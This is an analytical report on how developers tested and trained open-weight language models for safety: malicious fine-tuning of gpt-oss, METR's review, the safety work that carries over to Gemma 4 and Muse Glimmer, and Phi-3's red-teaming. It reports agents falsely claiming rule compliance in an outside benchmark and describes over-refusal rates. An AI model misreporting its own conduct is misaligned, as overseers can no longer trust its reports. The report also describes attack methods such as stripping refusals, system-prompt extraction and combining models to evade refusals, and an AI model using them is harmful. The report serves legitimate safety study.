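For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that carried solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training so they could use them in the final test.

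They compared the results with those of o3 and three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from the hosted model with clever prompts.

### Biology: large gains from removing refusals, small gains from specialist training

Wallace and colleagues give their biology scores in charts. The figures below come from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a Papernotes summary of the study that transcribes the charts. With one small exception, they fit the comparisons in the study's text. "Fully tuned" means that the model had its refusals removed and was given web browsing and the extra biology training.

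| Test (% score) | gpt-oss as shipped | Refusals removed | Fully tuned | Best of the three open rivals | o3 | Expert yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long biorisk questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3) | 72.0 | 20 |
| ProtocolQA (published lab procedures) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab procedures) | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

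The exception is tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench or from colleagues. The study's text puts the tuned model one point ahead of o3, but the transcribed chart puts it 1.2 points behind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) also reports a 1.2-point deficit. Either difference is too small to matter.

Many of the other differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. Some of the researchers' 95% confidence intervals are several percentage points wide. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so if a model answered each once and scored 28%, the margin of error would be about 8.5 points either way. Repeated attempts reduce that margin, but they can't make up for having so few questions. The apparent fall on ProtocolQA from 26.5% to 22.5% after the researchers removed refusals could easily be chance.

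The specialist biology training added surprisingly little. With its refusals removed and access to a web browser, the model already scored 75.4% on tacit knowledge, and the extra training raised that by 0.3 points. Across the four tests, the average gain was about two points. gpt-oss may already have been near the limit of what this kind of training could achieve, since OpenAI had put it through a great deal of reinforcement learning before the study began, or the specialist data may have been too limited. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for safety.

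The non-profit SecureBio, which works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On the three that have scores for both models, the fully tuned gpt-oss averaged 50.1% and o3 averaged 50.4%. On the fourth, a set of 101 virology questions, the fully tuned model scored 36.4%, but the version with only its refusals removed scored 42.2%. An attacker could have used that version instead. The gap may again be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that the researchers found the most dangerous version of the model.

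### Cybersecurity: little change

Specialist training barely improved the model's hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges, and that its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together, and no model completed any of them without hints.

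Wallace and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, and neither helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and the tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. It mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as mismanaging its time, misusing tools or abandoning a good approach too early.

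Retrying might help an attacker more than training the model. The researchers modelled the chance of solving a challenge at least once in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means retries tend to fail in the same way, so each one helps less. From the measured scores, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

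That many attempts on a company's live network would probably set off alarms. But someone looking for flaws in a copy of open-source software can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, and downloaded weights have no usage limit and no account for OpenAI to close. The researchers acknowledge that well-resourced attackers could work this way. This is one of the few places in the study where the difference between an open and a hosted model directly affects the risk estimate.

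### Whether the tuned model was really below "High"

OpenAI's first conclusion was that even the tuned model did not reach "High" in either domain. For biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The study's main evidence is that the tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High".

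The argument is fairly strong for cybersecurity, because every model failed the tests on simulated networks. It is weaker for biology. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed the study's methods, described o3 as close to OpenAI's "High" threshold, so a model that matches o3 is close to it too. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four established biology tests. By July, OpenAI was treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology.

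The case therefore depends heavily on the two tests of finding mistakes in laboratory work. The tuned model scored well below the experts on both, with 28.2% against 54% on ProtocolQA and 25.7% against 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. That shortfall is reassuring if a novice needs help finding such mistakes to produce a weapon, but the model's strength on the other tests is more worrying if the novice could get that help elsewhere, such as from a textbook or an acquaintance.

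It is also unclear how close the team came to the worst case. In an article on OpenAI's public red-teaming prize, Infosecurity Magazine quoted Wallace describing the aim as a rough "upper bound" on possible harm. Yet OpenAI's model card describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds, because better tools around the model could raise them. The card's description is more accurate, because Wallace and colleagues list several things an attacker might do that they didn't, such as dividing work among several copies of the model or restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Later attackers will also have better software and stronger models to learn from, and they can apply both to weights published in 2025.

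The threshold concerns novices, but the study's imagined attacker, who fine-tunes the model, is an expert with a large budget. This part of the design is sound, because one capable group could tune the model and post the result for thousands of novices to download. The study tests how much help the tuned model could give, rather than whether a novice could make it. Zhang argues that developers should state such assumptions before testing, including an attacker's skills, organisation, money and time. OpenAI specified the skills and money fairly well, but said little about how long the attacker would keep trying.

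In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, saw a roughly 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as "High". That is a large chance of error for a decision OpenAI can't reverse, though Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and still thought the release made the world safer on balance.

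### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with open models. In most of the biology tests, at least one other open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested rival models without such training and mostly without a browser. It therefore probably underestimated how dangerous the rivals could become, which made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it would have in a fairer comparison.

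TroubleshootingBench fits the conclusion less well. The tuned model scored 25.7% and the best rival 18.4%, a relative improvement of about 40%, and even the model as shipped did significantly better than all three rivals. Experts wrote this test from procedures they had used themselves that weren't online, so a model couldn't have just memorised the answers. It may be the best of the four measures of practical help. Mowshowitz thought the results included a potentially substantial jump, which seems right for this test.

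Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-centre chip. A model that performs only as well as Kimi K2 but costs far less to run and retrain could give many more people the same ability. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

The more serious problem, as with Meta's releases, is that the baseline can keep rising. If every developer accepts a release that beats the best existing open model by up to 3 points on TroubleshootingBench, four such releases could raise the best open score from the tuned gpt-oss's 25.7% to 37.7%, above the expert yardstick of 36.4%.

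Something like this happened while OpenAI was doing the study. At first the main rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an untuned version of that model. When Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with its tuned model. The estimate of marginal risk fell, although gpt-oss had not become any safer.

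Scores from the following year suggest that the baseline has kept rising. OpenAI's worst-case gpt-oss scored 48.8% on molecular biology and 53.6% on human pathogens. In Meta's August 2026 comparison, which used tests with the same names, Kimi K3 scored about 10 points higher on molecular biology and 6 points higher on human pathogens. Even the largest Gemma 4 scored slightly higher than gpt-oss on both. The two companies may have run the tests differently, but the upward trend is clear enough. A developer using OpenAI's 2025 reasoning today could justify releasing a considerably more dangerous model.

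Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps doesn't carry open models to "High" or "Critical". OpenAI applied both standards to gpt-oss. Mowshowitz considered the combination the right rule, provided that a bad result would have stopped the release. Because gpt-oss passed, its release doesn't show whether a bad result would have stopped it.

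The marginal argument is reasonable if Chinese developers are going to publish stronger models anyway, because restraint by OpenAI would then give up the benefits of openness and prevent little misuse. But this assumes that the release doesn't affect other developers' plans. Mowshowitz objected to the release mainly because gpt-oss exposes its full reasoning, and rivals can train their own models on that text. If he is right, the release raises the baseline by more than its own scores show, and a comparison with models that exist on the day of release won't capture that effect.

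The marginal comparison leaves out two risks. The International AI Safety Report warns that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and gpt-oss went through much the same safety training as OpenAI's closed models. An attacker can also use both kinds of model together, asking a stronger closed model the harmless-looking questions and the open model only those that the closed one refuses. The outside reviewers recommended measuring this combination. OpenAI declined because its closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests, so the experiment would have shown little. For the same reason, tests built from harmless questions can't detect this danger.

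### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI agents' hacking abilities, to examine the method. According to OpenAI, the reviewers received an early draft of the study, non-public details of the training data and methods, and a one-hour question session with the study's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

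METR's part is the easiest to assess because it published its own account. OpenAI showed METR the draft, a description of the data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the malicious fine-tuning. METR did not test gpt-oss. OpenAI considered the reviewers' advice when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss, but METR checked the finished study only after OpenAI had published it. METR's review is therefore much better evidence about the method than about the results.

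OpenAI also set limits on METR's advice. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, address how to draw out dangerous abilities or add tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR offered no judgement on whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the final study, though it says its conclusions did not change.

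Within those limits, the review clearly improved the work. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only established biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI added the training on deliberately flawed procedures after METR asked for data closer to ProtocolQA. It also reported how often low scores were due to refusals rather than a lack of ability, and described its imagined attacker more precisely.

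OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted 8. METR considered five of its six urgent requests fulfilled. OpenAI rejected a proposal to let the model attempt every task several times and keep the best result. It had tried this on some of the tests and expected little more from doing it on all of them. OpenAI also rejected a suggestion to stop using ProtocolQA when deciding whether a model is "High" because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measures a skill that the other tests miss, which seems right given how much the final conclusion depends on it.

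OpenAI met METR's most important request only in part. METR wanted clear criteria for calling a model "High", such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what they are, how it chose them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not that it was below "High". OpenAI could also reinterpret the thresholds without outsiders noticing, so they offer only weak protection against a rising baseline.

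### How much work this took

Wallace and colleagues don't disclose how much computing power they used or how many hours they worked. The seven-figure budget is the imagined attacker's, and OpenAI may have spent a different amount. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which Mowshowitz prices at $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud rates. At those rates, $1 million buys 250,000 to 500,000 hours, or roughly 12% to 24% of the original training run. Using anything like that amount would be a serious investment by OpenAI, but a tenth of it would be a small expense for a large AI company.

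With a budget at the upper end of seven figures, the attacker could pay for all the computing used in the original training run. OpenAI assumed that this attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch, so it either had a budget at the lower end in mind or expected the attacker to lack enough expertise and data.

The study has five authors, who thank eight colleagues for specific work such as running tests, designing the hacking exercises and coordinating the reviewers. Some of these thirteen people may have spent only a few days on it. The model card names about 120 contributors to gpt-oss as a whole. The project ran for at least several weeks, since Kimi K2 appeared in July 2025, partway through the work, and OpenAI published the study on 5 August.

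Human expertise may have been a larger cost than these names suggest. For TroubleshootingBench, biologists with doctorates wrote up more than 100 procedures from their own laboratory work. OpenAI kept 52 of them, with three questions each, and had 12 other experts take part of the test to set a baseline. It later listed the benchmark among the biology tests for GPT-5.2-Codex, a closed model from December 2025, so some of the money spent on making gpt-oss safe to release also paid for testing later products.

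### OpenAI's closed models in the same months

OpenAI ran many of the same tests for dangerous capabilities on its hosted models. It also already routinely made versions of those models that don't refuse, most recently of ChatGPT agent. For gpt-oss, it added training designed to make the model more dangerous, an outside review of that training, and a comparison with rival open models.

The closest match in ability to gpt-oss-120b is o4-mini, which it approaches on general tests. OpenAI put o4-mini through malicious fine-tuning, but as a trial for the gpt-oss study and after the model was on sale. Although OpenAI released both models in the same year, it tested the downloadable one more demandingly before release. At least for this kind of testing, OpenAI seems to have done extra safety work because the model was open.

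That doesn't make gpt-oss the better-tested model overall. OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5, within days of gpt-oss, and METR wrote a separate evaluation of GPT-5. Hosted products also need work on monitoring and filters.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the gpt-oss tests but pointed out that OpenAI had earlier committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously. According to Adler, whom Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI did not keep the commitment and later removed it without announcement. There are good reasons to test closed models this way too, since a thief could steal their weights, customers can fine-tune some hosted models, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The difference in testing between gpt-oss and the closed models therefore reflects both extra care for the open model and a lower standard for the others than OpenAI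 had once promised.

### Later releases and other companies

OpenAI released two more open-weight models later in 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify text according to a safety policy that the user supplies (Neowin, *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*). OpenAI isn't known to have repeated the malicious fine-tuning on them. Repeating it would probably have added little, because anyone who wanted a dangerous model could start from the already public gpt-oss. A new and much stronger open model would be the real test of OpenAI's commitment, but OpenAI had not listed one by early November 2026.

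No comparable published study is known for Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi or Meta's Muse models. Wallace and colleagues write that developers usually reported how often the released version refuses unsafe requests, and cite the 2024 technical papers on Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not visibly ask what malicious fine-tuning would do to their open models.

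Meta has since committed to essentially the same test for its frontier models. Outsiders can't compare its effort with OpenAI's until Meta publishes scores for a retrained copy of Muse Spark Open.

Google and Microsoft may have run such tests without publishing them. If they haven't, cost is a weak excuse. The first stage of OpenAI's method, removing refusals, took only a short additional round of training and produced most of the increase on the long biorisk questions. Google and Microsoft could run that stage on every model they publish.

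## Safety work carried over from the closed flagship

When OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, it reused the training software behind its o-series, a line of hosted reasoning models, and several biology tests it had already run on those models. Once a company has built filters, training examples and tests for a flagship, it can apply them to an open model for much less than it spent building them.

The table shows which safety work can carry over from the closed flagship. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, and a red team attacks a model to find its failures.

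| Work done for the flagship | What carries over | What the company must redo | What the open model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filters | Rules and classifiers that pick out harmful text | A pass over the new model's training data | A server that can block what the filter missed |
| Safety training sets and reward models | Sample requests, good answers and a way to score new ones | The training, because new weights start without it | Permanence, since an owner can train the behaviour away |
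| Test suites | Questions, grading rules and older models' scores | Running and grading the tests on each new model | Validity once an owner changes the weights |
| Red-team staff | Knowledge of how earlier models failed | Fresh attacks on the new model | The chance to fix flaws they find after release |
| The flagship's behaviour, through distillation | Habits that show up in the outputs used for training | Tests of whether the smaller model learned them | Habits that the training prompts never brought out |

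A company can use the same filter or test on both its open model and its closed flagship, but a specialist who spends a week attacking the open model isn't attacking the flagship that week. Staff hours would therefore show a company's priorities better than a list of shared tools. Google DeepMind credits its internal safety teams with helping to develop Gemma 4, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the dangerous-capability tests of gpt-oss, but neither company has published how many hours this work took.

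### Gemma 4: Gemini's evaluations, without the scores

Google DeepMind's launch post for Gemma 4 repeats the promise of equal infrastructure security. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) makes the more relevant claim that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models", and the model card repeats it.

The claim is plausible for test questions. Google has one set of safety policies for its generative models, covering child sexual abuse, dangerous content, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Questions written for Gemini under those policies would suit Gemma with little change.

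Google had to repeat more of the work in training. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, states that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Gemma therefore didn't start with Gemini's trained refusals in its weights, and Google had to filter the data and do the safety training for the new family. According to the Google DeepMind model card, staff filtered for child sexual abuse material at several stages and used automated tools to remove some personal information. For post-training, they also dropped examples with unsafe or toxic answers.

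Google may still have distilled Gemma from Gemini, because a student model can start from random weights and learn from a teacher's outputs. The two families share a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, and this would make distillation easier. But the technical report doesn't name a teacher, so it isn't evidence that Gemma's behaviour came from Gemini's.

Google DeepMind tested the finished models with automated and human evaluations. It switched off all safety filters first, which is the right design for a downloadable model. With text and image prompts, models of every size "produced minimal policy violations". They improved on earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and "unjustified refusals" (refusals of harmless requests) stayed low.

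The report gives no figures for these safety results, though it gives Gemma's mathematics and coding scores to a tenth of a point. Without the number of harmful prompts, the violation rate or the rate of unjustified refusals, a reader can't tell whether "minimal" means one violation in a thousand or one in twenty.

The comparison is also with Gemma 3 rather than Gemini, so Gemma 4 could improve greatly and still break Google's policies more often than Gemini does. To back up the claim of equal treatment, Google would need to publish Gemma 4's and Gemini's scores on the same questions and the score each had to reach. A smaller gap is that the reported results cover only text and image prompts, although three of the five sizes accept audio. The technical report also describes balancing "development speed with targeted safety testing", which sounds more selective than running every test Gemini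 goes through.

Outside results show how much the missing details matter. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used 647 harmful requests from three existing collections. The largest Gemma 4 answered 12 of them (about 2%) at the strictest of three levels, 71 at the middle level, and 340 (53%) at the most lenient. A description like "minimal" would fit the 2% result but not the 53% one. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered more at every level, with at least 27 at the strictest and 482 at the most lenient, so Gemma looks fairly cautious for an open model of its size. The comparison doesn't include Gemini.

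Some of the safety work Google DeepMind carried over is poorly suited to an open model. The company says it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage", but it can't see what people do with private copies. It also publishes each Gemma 4 model in two forms, one that is only pretrained and one that is also trained to follow instructions. Only the second received the safety training. The pretrained form benefits from the data filters, but it was never trained to refuse requests, so users have no refusal training to remove.

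### gpt-oss: GPT-4o's filters and parity on jailbreaks

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the training text for harmful material, especially dangerous biology. It reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, a hosted model from 2024, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. OpenAI had to run them over trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and generate, but it had already decided what to filter out.

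Reusing the filters would also have carried over their blind spots, and a downloaded copy has no server-side filter to make up for them.

To teach gpt-oss when to refuse requests, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to consider written safety rules before it answers. The rest of the post-training resembled that of o3. These were existing methods, and OpenAI could check how well they had worked on gpt-oss by giving it the same tests as o4-mini, the hosted model closest to it in ability.

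The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the model behaved safely, according to the OpenAI model card. The first two rows are unweighted averages across the categories OpenAI reported.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks (4 categories) | 98.6 | 97.3 | 98.2 |
| Harmful requests in realistic conversations (11 categories) | 88.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
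| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Resisting a user who tries to override the system message | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. The two larger models resisted jailbreaks about equally well, so the training method seems to have transferred well. On the realistic conversations, OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, beat o4-mini in nine categories, tied in one and lost only on requests about violent wrongdoing.

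gpt-oss may not stay as resistant to jailbreaks as o4-mini, because OpenAI tested the models against known jailbreaks. OpenAI can protect o4-mini against new ones, but not the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

The last two rows show where the recipe worked less well. A system message contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service, such as "never discuss medication doses". OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize these over a user's requests. But users extracted the secret message from gpt-oss-120b in 16.8% of attempts, against 0.7% for o4-mini. The smaller gpt-oss model was much worse than either at resisting an override. OpenAI says it needs more research to understand why.

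This weakness matters because a company that builds a service on gpt-oss doesn't get OpenAI's server-side protections, so it depends more on the model following the system message even under attack. OpenAI points out that the company can fine-tune the model to resist attacks it encounters. This is an advantage of open weights, but the company has to do the work and pay for it.

OpenAI also chose not to train gpt-oss to keep its written reasoning free of harmful content, because a model trained that way might learn to hide bad intentions. This makes the reasoning more useful for monitoring, but it can contain text that breaks OpenAI's own policies. OpenAI can filter or summarise a hosted model's reasoning before users see it, but it leaves this job to developers who use gpt-oss and advises them to do it.

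### Muse Glimmer: what distillation passed on

Muse Glimmer should be the best case for inherited behaviour, because Meta used Muse Spark as its teacher at several stages of training. Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), describes these stages in some detail.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. During pretraining, Meta trained Glimmer to match Muse Spark's probabilities, using Muse Spark's 256 most probable tokens at each step out of a vocabulary of about 202,000. The training reduces the sum of p × log(p/q) over the tokens, where p is the probability Muse Spark gives a token and q is the probability Glimmer gives it. The sum is zero when the two models agree.

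Distillation can pass on refusals from a teacher model to a student model without anyone writing a rule. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, a safety-trained teacher gives a 95% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 5% to one that begins an answer. A student that gives each token 50% receives a penalty of 0.49 for differing from the teacher, and training pushes it towards refusing.

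However, Meta recorded these probabilities while Muse Spark was still in pretraining, before the post-training that normally teaches refusals. At that point, Muse Spark was only predicting what comes next in ordinary text. Glimmer learned from these probabilities for the first 95% of its pretraining and from the text alone for the rest. Glimmer's pretraining could therefore pass on much of Muse Spark's knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, but little of the cautious behavior Muse Spark learned later.

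The technical report describes filtering the pretraining data for quality, duplicates and leaked test questions, but doesn't mention a filter for dangerous subjects. Meta might still have used one to limit the models' dangerous knowledge. If so, gaps in the teacher's knowledge could carry over to the other model, because Meta said in its launch announcement, reprinted by IT-Online, that it trained the two on a similar mix of data.

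Safe behaviour was more likely to carry over to Glimmer in post-training. Meta had Muse Spark write examples of an AI agent using tools such as email and files to carry out a task. In some, an attacker had hidden instructions in the data that a tool returned. Meta discarded the examples in which Muse Spark obeyed the attacker, refused a legitimate task or failed to finish the job, and Glimmer learned from the rest.

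To teach Glimmer to protect privacy, Meta gave Muse Spark detailed instructions about what to share and with whom, then deleted the instructions from the transcripts and trained Glimmer on what remained. Glimmer learned to behave carefully without being given the instructions.

Meta also used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step. This could have transferred refusals directly if the prompts included dangerous requests, but Meta doesn't say in its account of the stage whether they did. The transcripts it collected from Muse Spark's earlier training runs were mainly about reasoning and tool use, and Meta selected them for high reward.

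Alongside distillation, Meta reused what it calls "established alignment recipes" and added new safety examples for Glimmer. It then applied reinforcement learning that penalised policy violations, and repeatedly tested and corrected intermediate versions. Combining these methods is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes it hard to tell from Glimmer's final behaviour how much of that behaviour came from the teacher.

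The published safety scores don't separate the two either:

| Test (%) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information shared wrongly (lower is better) | 26.4 | 12.1 | 53.4 |
| Necessary information shared | 64.8 | 53.0 | 66.9 |
| Success rate of hidden-instruction attacks (lower is better) | 28.4 | 25.6 | 40.3 |
| Usefulness on the tasks in the attack test | 94.2 | 90.8 | 92.7 |

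Glimmer did much better than Qwen at protecting privacy and resisting attacks, and was about as useful. Gemma was safer still on both, though it shared less of the necessary information. Gemma was trained without Muse Spark's help, so a small model can evidently reach similar scores in other ways. Meta's scorecard doesn't include Muse Spark, so it can't show whether Glimmer is as safe as its teacher.

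There is less evidence on refusals. Neither the scorecard nor Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives a refusal rate for harmful requests. For common uses such as chat, the card describes tests of Glimmer running with safeguards that filter prompts and answers. Google DeepMind tested Gemma without filters, so a downloader can learn more about the weights from those results.

Meta also carried over some test results. For example, it inferred Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control ratings from Muse Spark's, although its launch announcement says it assessed Glimmer for open release "across all relevant categories".

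An outside test gives some reason to doubt that good habits transfer reliably from the closed model to the open one. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examines whether AI agents break rules during realistic work and what they write in their final reports. In 12 of 19 sampled runs where Glimmer had broken a rule, it falsely reported compliance. Meta had removed synthetic training transcripts that contained false claims of success, a closely related fault, but this evidently didn't make Glimmer honest about breaking rules. Without a score for Muse Spark, Glimmer's teacher, it is unclear whether Glimmer learned the habit from it.

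The Gemma results in the same test suggest that models built with the same recipe don't always behave alike. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 such runs, and the 31-billion-parameter model did so in 4 of 20. These samples are small, but the gap is wide for two models of similar size from the same family. If safety varies this much between them, a company can't assume that it will carry over from a flagship to a small student model, which is a larger step.

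A student model can also inherit unwanted behavior from its teacher. Meta addressed one case of this by removing transcripts that revealed Muse Spark's identity, so that Glimmer wouldn't pick up "unintended identity behavior". Muse Spark's poor result on the agentic misalignment test suggests another trait that would be undesirable in a student model.

Meta could largely determine how much of Muse Spark's safety work carried over to Glimmer by running the same refusal and honesty tests on both models and on a version of Glimmer trained without Muse Spark's safety examples. Meta has made a similar comparison for ability and found that on-policy distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of Glimmer's size.

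### Who gets charged for shared work

Reuse makes it hard to say what share of a company's safety spending goes to open models. In a hypothetical case, a company might spend 100 units building a safety pipeline and using it on the flagship, then another 5 running the same pipeline on an open model.

If the company charges the pipeline to the flagship, the open model's share is 5/105, or about 5%. If it does the same work but splits the pipeline's cost equally between the two models, the open model's share is (50 + 5)/105, or about 52%.

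If the developer then adds a study costing 20 that only the open model needs, such as an adversarial fine-tuning test, the open model's share rises fourfold under the first rule, from 5% to 20% (25/125). Under the equal split, it rises only from 52% to 60%.

A "share of safety spending" therefore means little unless the company explains its accounting rule. Charging the pipeline to the flagship makes sense if the company would have built it anyway, which is probably true of most of the filters and tests described here. An equal split is harder to defend for a small model that brings in little money. But charging the pipeline to the flagship makes the open model look almost unprotected, even though it benefits from most of the work that the 100 units paid for.

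Real safety costs would be harder to assign to a single model. OpenAI developed a laboratory test for gpt-oss and later used it on a hosted coding model, so some safety work carries over from open models to closed ones. If Microsoft's Phi models acquired some of their caution from the OpenAI models reportedly used to train them, OpenAI paid for part of Phi's safety work.

The extra amount a company spends because it is releasing weights is more informative than the share. In the example, this amount is 5 before the study and 25 after it, regardless of the accounting rule used.

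### Two ways to read the reuse

On a favourable reading, reuse gives small models protection they would not otherwise get. No company would spend 100 units on safety for a model that people run free on a laptop, but for 5 units it can give that model filters, refusals and tests that took years to develop. The gpt-oss results support this reading, since an open model matched a paid one on jailbreaks and did better on most realistic harmful requests.

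The less favourable reading is that reuse lets a company skip the work that open release specifically requires. A company designing a safety pipeline for a hosted model can assume that attackers will only send prompts and that it can fix mistakes later. It can then run the whole pipeline on an open model without learning what happens when somebody retrains the weights.

The right reading depends largely on whom the safeguard protects. Glimmer's resistance to hidden instructions and its privacy training protect its owner from other people, so the owner has good reason to keep them. An owner who wants dangerous help, however, will try to remove the model's refusals, which are there to protect everyone else. Inherited safety work can therefore be very good value for protecting owners but nearly worthless for protecting other people from them.

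Meta's new safety examples for Glimmer mostly concern agents that handle tools and personal data, so they address the risks of running an assistant at home more than deliberate misuse.

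## Safety training and data filtering done for the open model

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off its filters, so a developer that wants to limit how others use it has to build the limits into the weights. Microsoft and Meta have described training an open model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have also tried to make such protections more durable, either by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by training a model so that later changes to its weights weaken them less.

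### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle for Phi-3

In 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3, a family of open models with 3.8 billion to 14 billion parameters, the smallest of which runs on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company made the models safer through a "break-fix" cycle, in which one team repeatedly found safety failures and another fixed them.

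The training team began with public collections of harmful requests and suitable answers, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite some of the answers. The team used this material in two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, becoming more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one.

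The team trained several versions on different mixtures of data, ran automated tests of safety and quality, and sent the best ones to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently. The red team tried to make these versions produce harmful content. The training team then turned the failures into new examples, retrained the model and tested it again.

Haider and colleagues report that harmful answers to the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average over "several rounds", but they don't say how many. That figure probably overstates the method's effectiveness, because the red team's findings guided the retraining and the researchers don't mention holding back any prompts for a final test.

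The team also ran standard tests on Phi-3, its predecessor Phi-2 and other companies' open models. The first two columns come from XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that look risky. The last column comes from simulated conversations in which GPT-4 tried to persuade the model to go against its training.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Jailbreak conversations with a harmful answer (%) |
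|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 15.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0 | 23.2 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5 | 26.4 | 10.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5 | 2.4 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 0.8 | 15.6 |

Phi-2 refused 3 of the 200 harmful prompts, so Microsoft evidently put far more effort into refusals for Phi-3. The improvement against jailbreaks was much smaller. The two tests are scored differently, but the results suggest that the training worked best against direct requests for harmful content.

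Safety training also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Phi-3-small refused more than a quarter of them. Haider and colleagues write that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium on this test, which understates the difference. Llama 3 refused a few more of the harmful prompts and wrongly refused 6 harmless ones, compared with 31 for Phi-3-medium. A company can easily raise a model's refusal rate by making it refuse more requests of every kind, so the rate means little without the number of false refusals.

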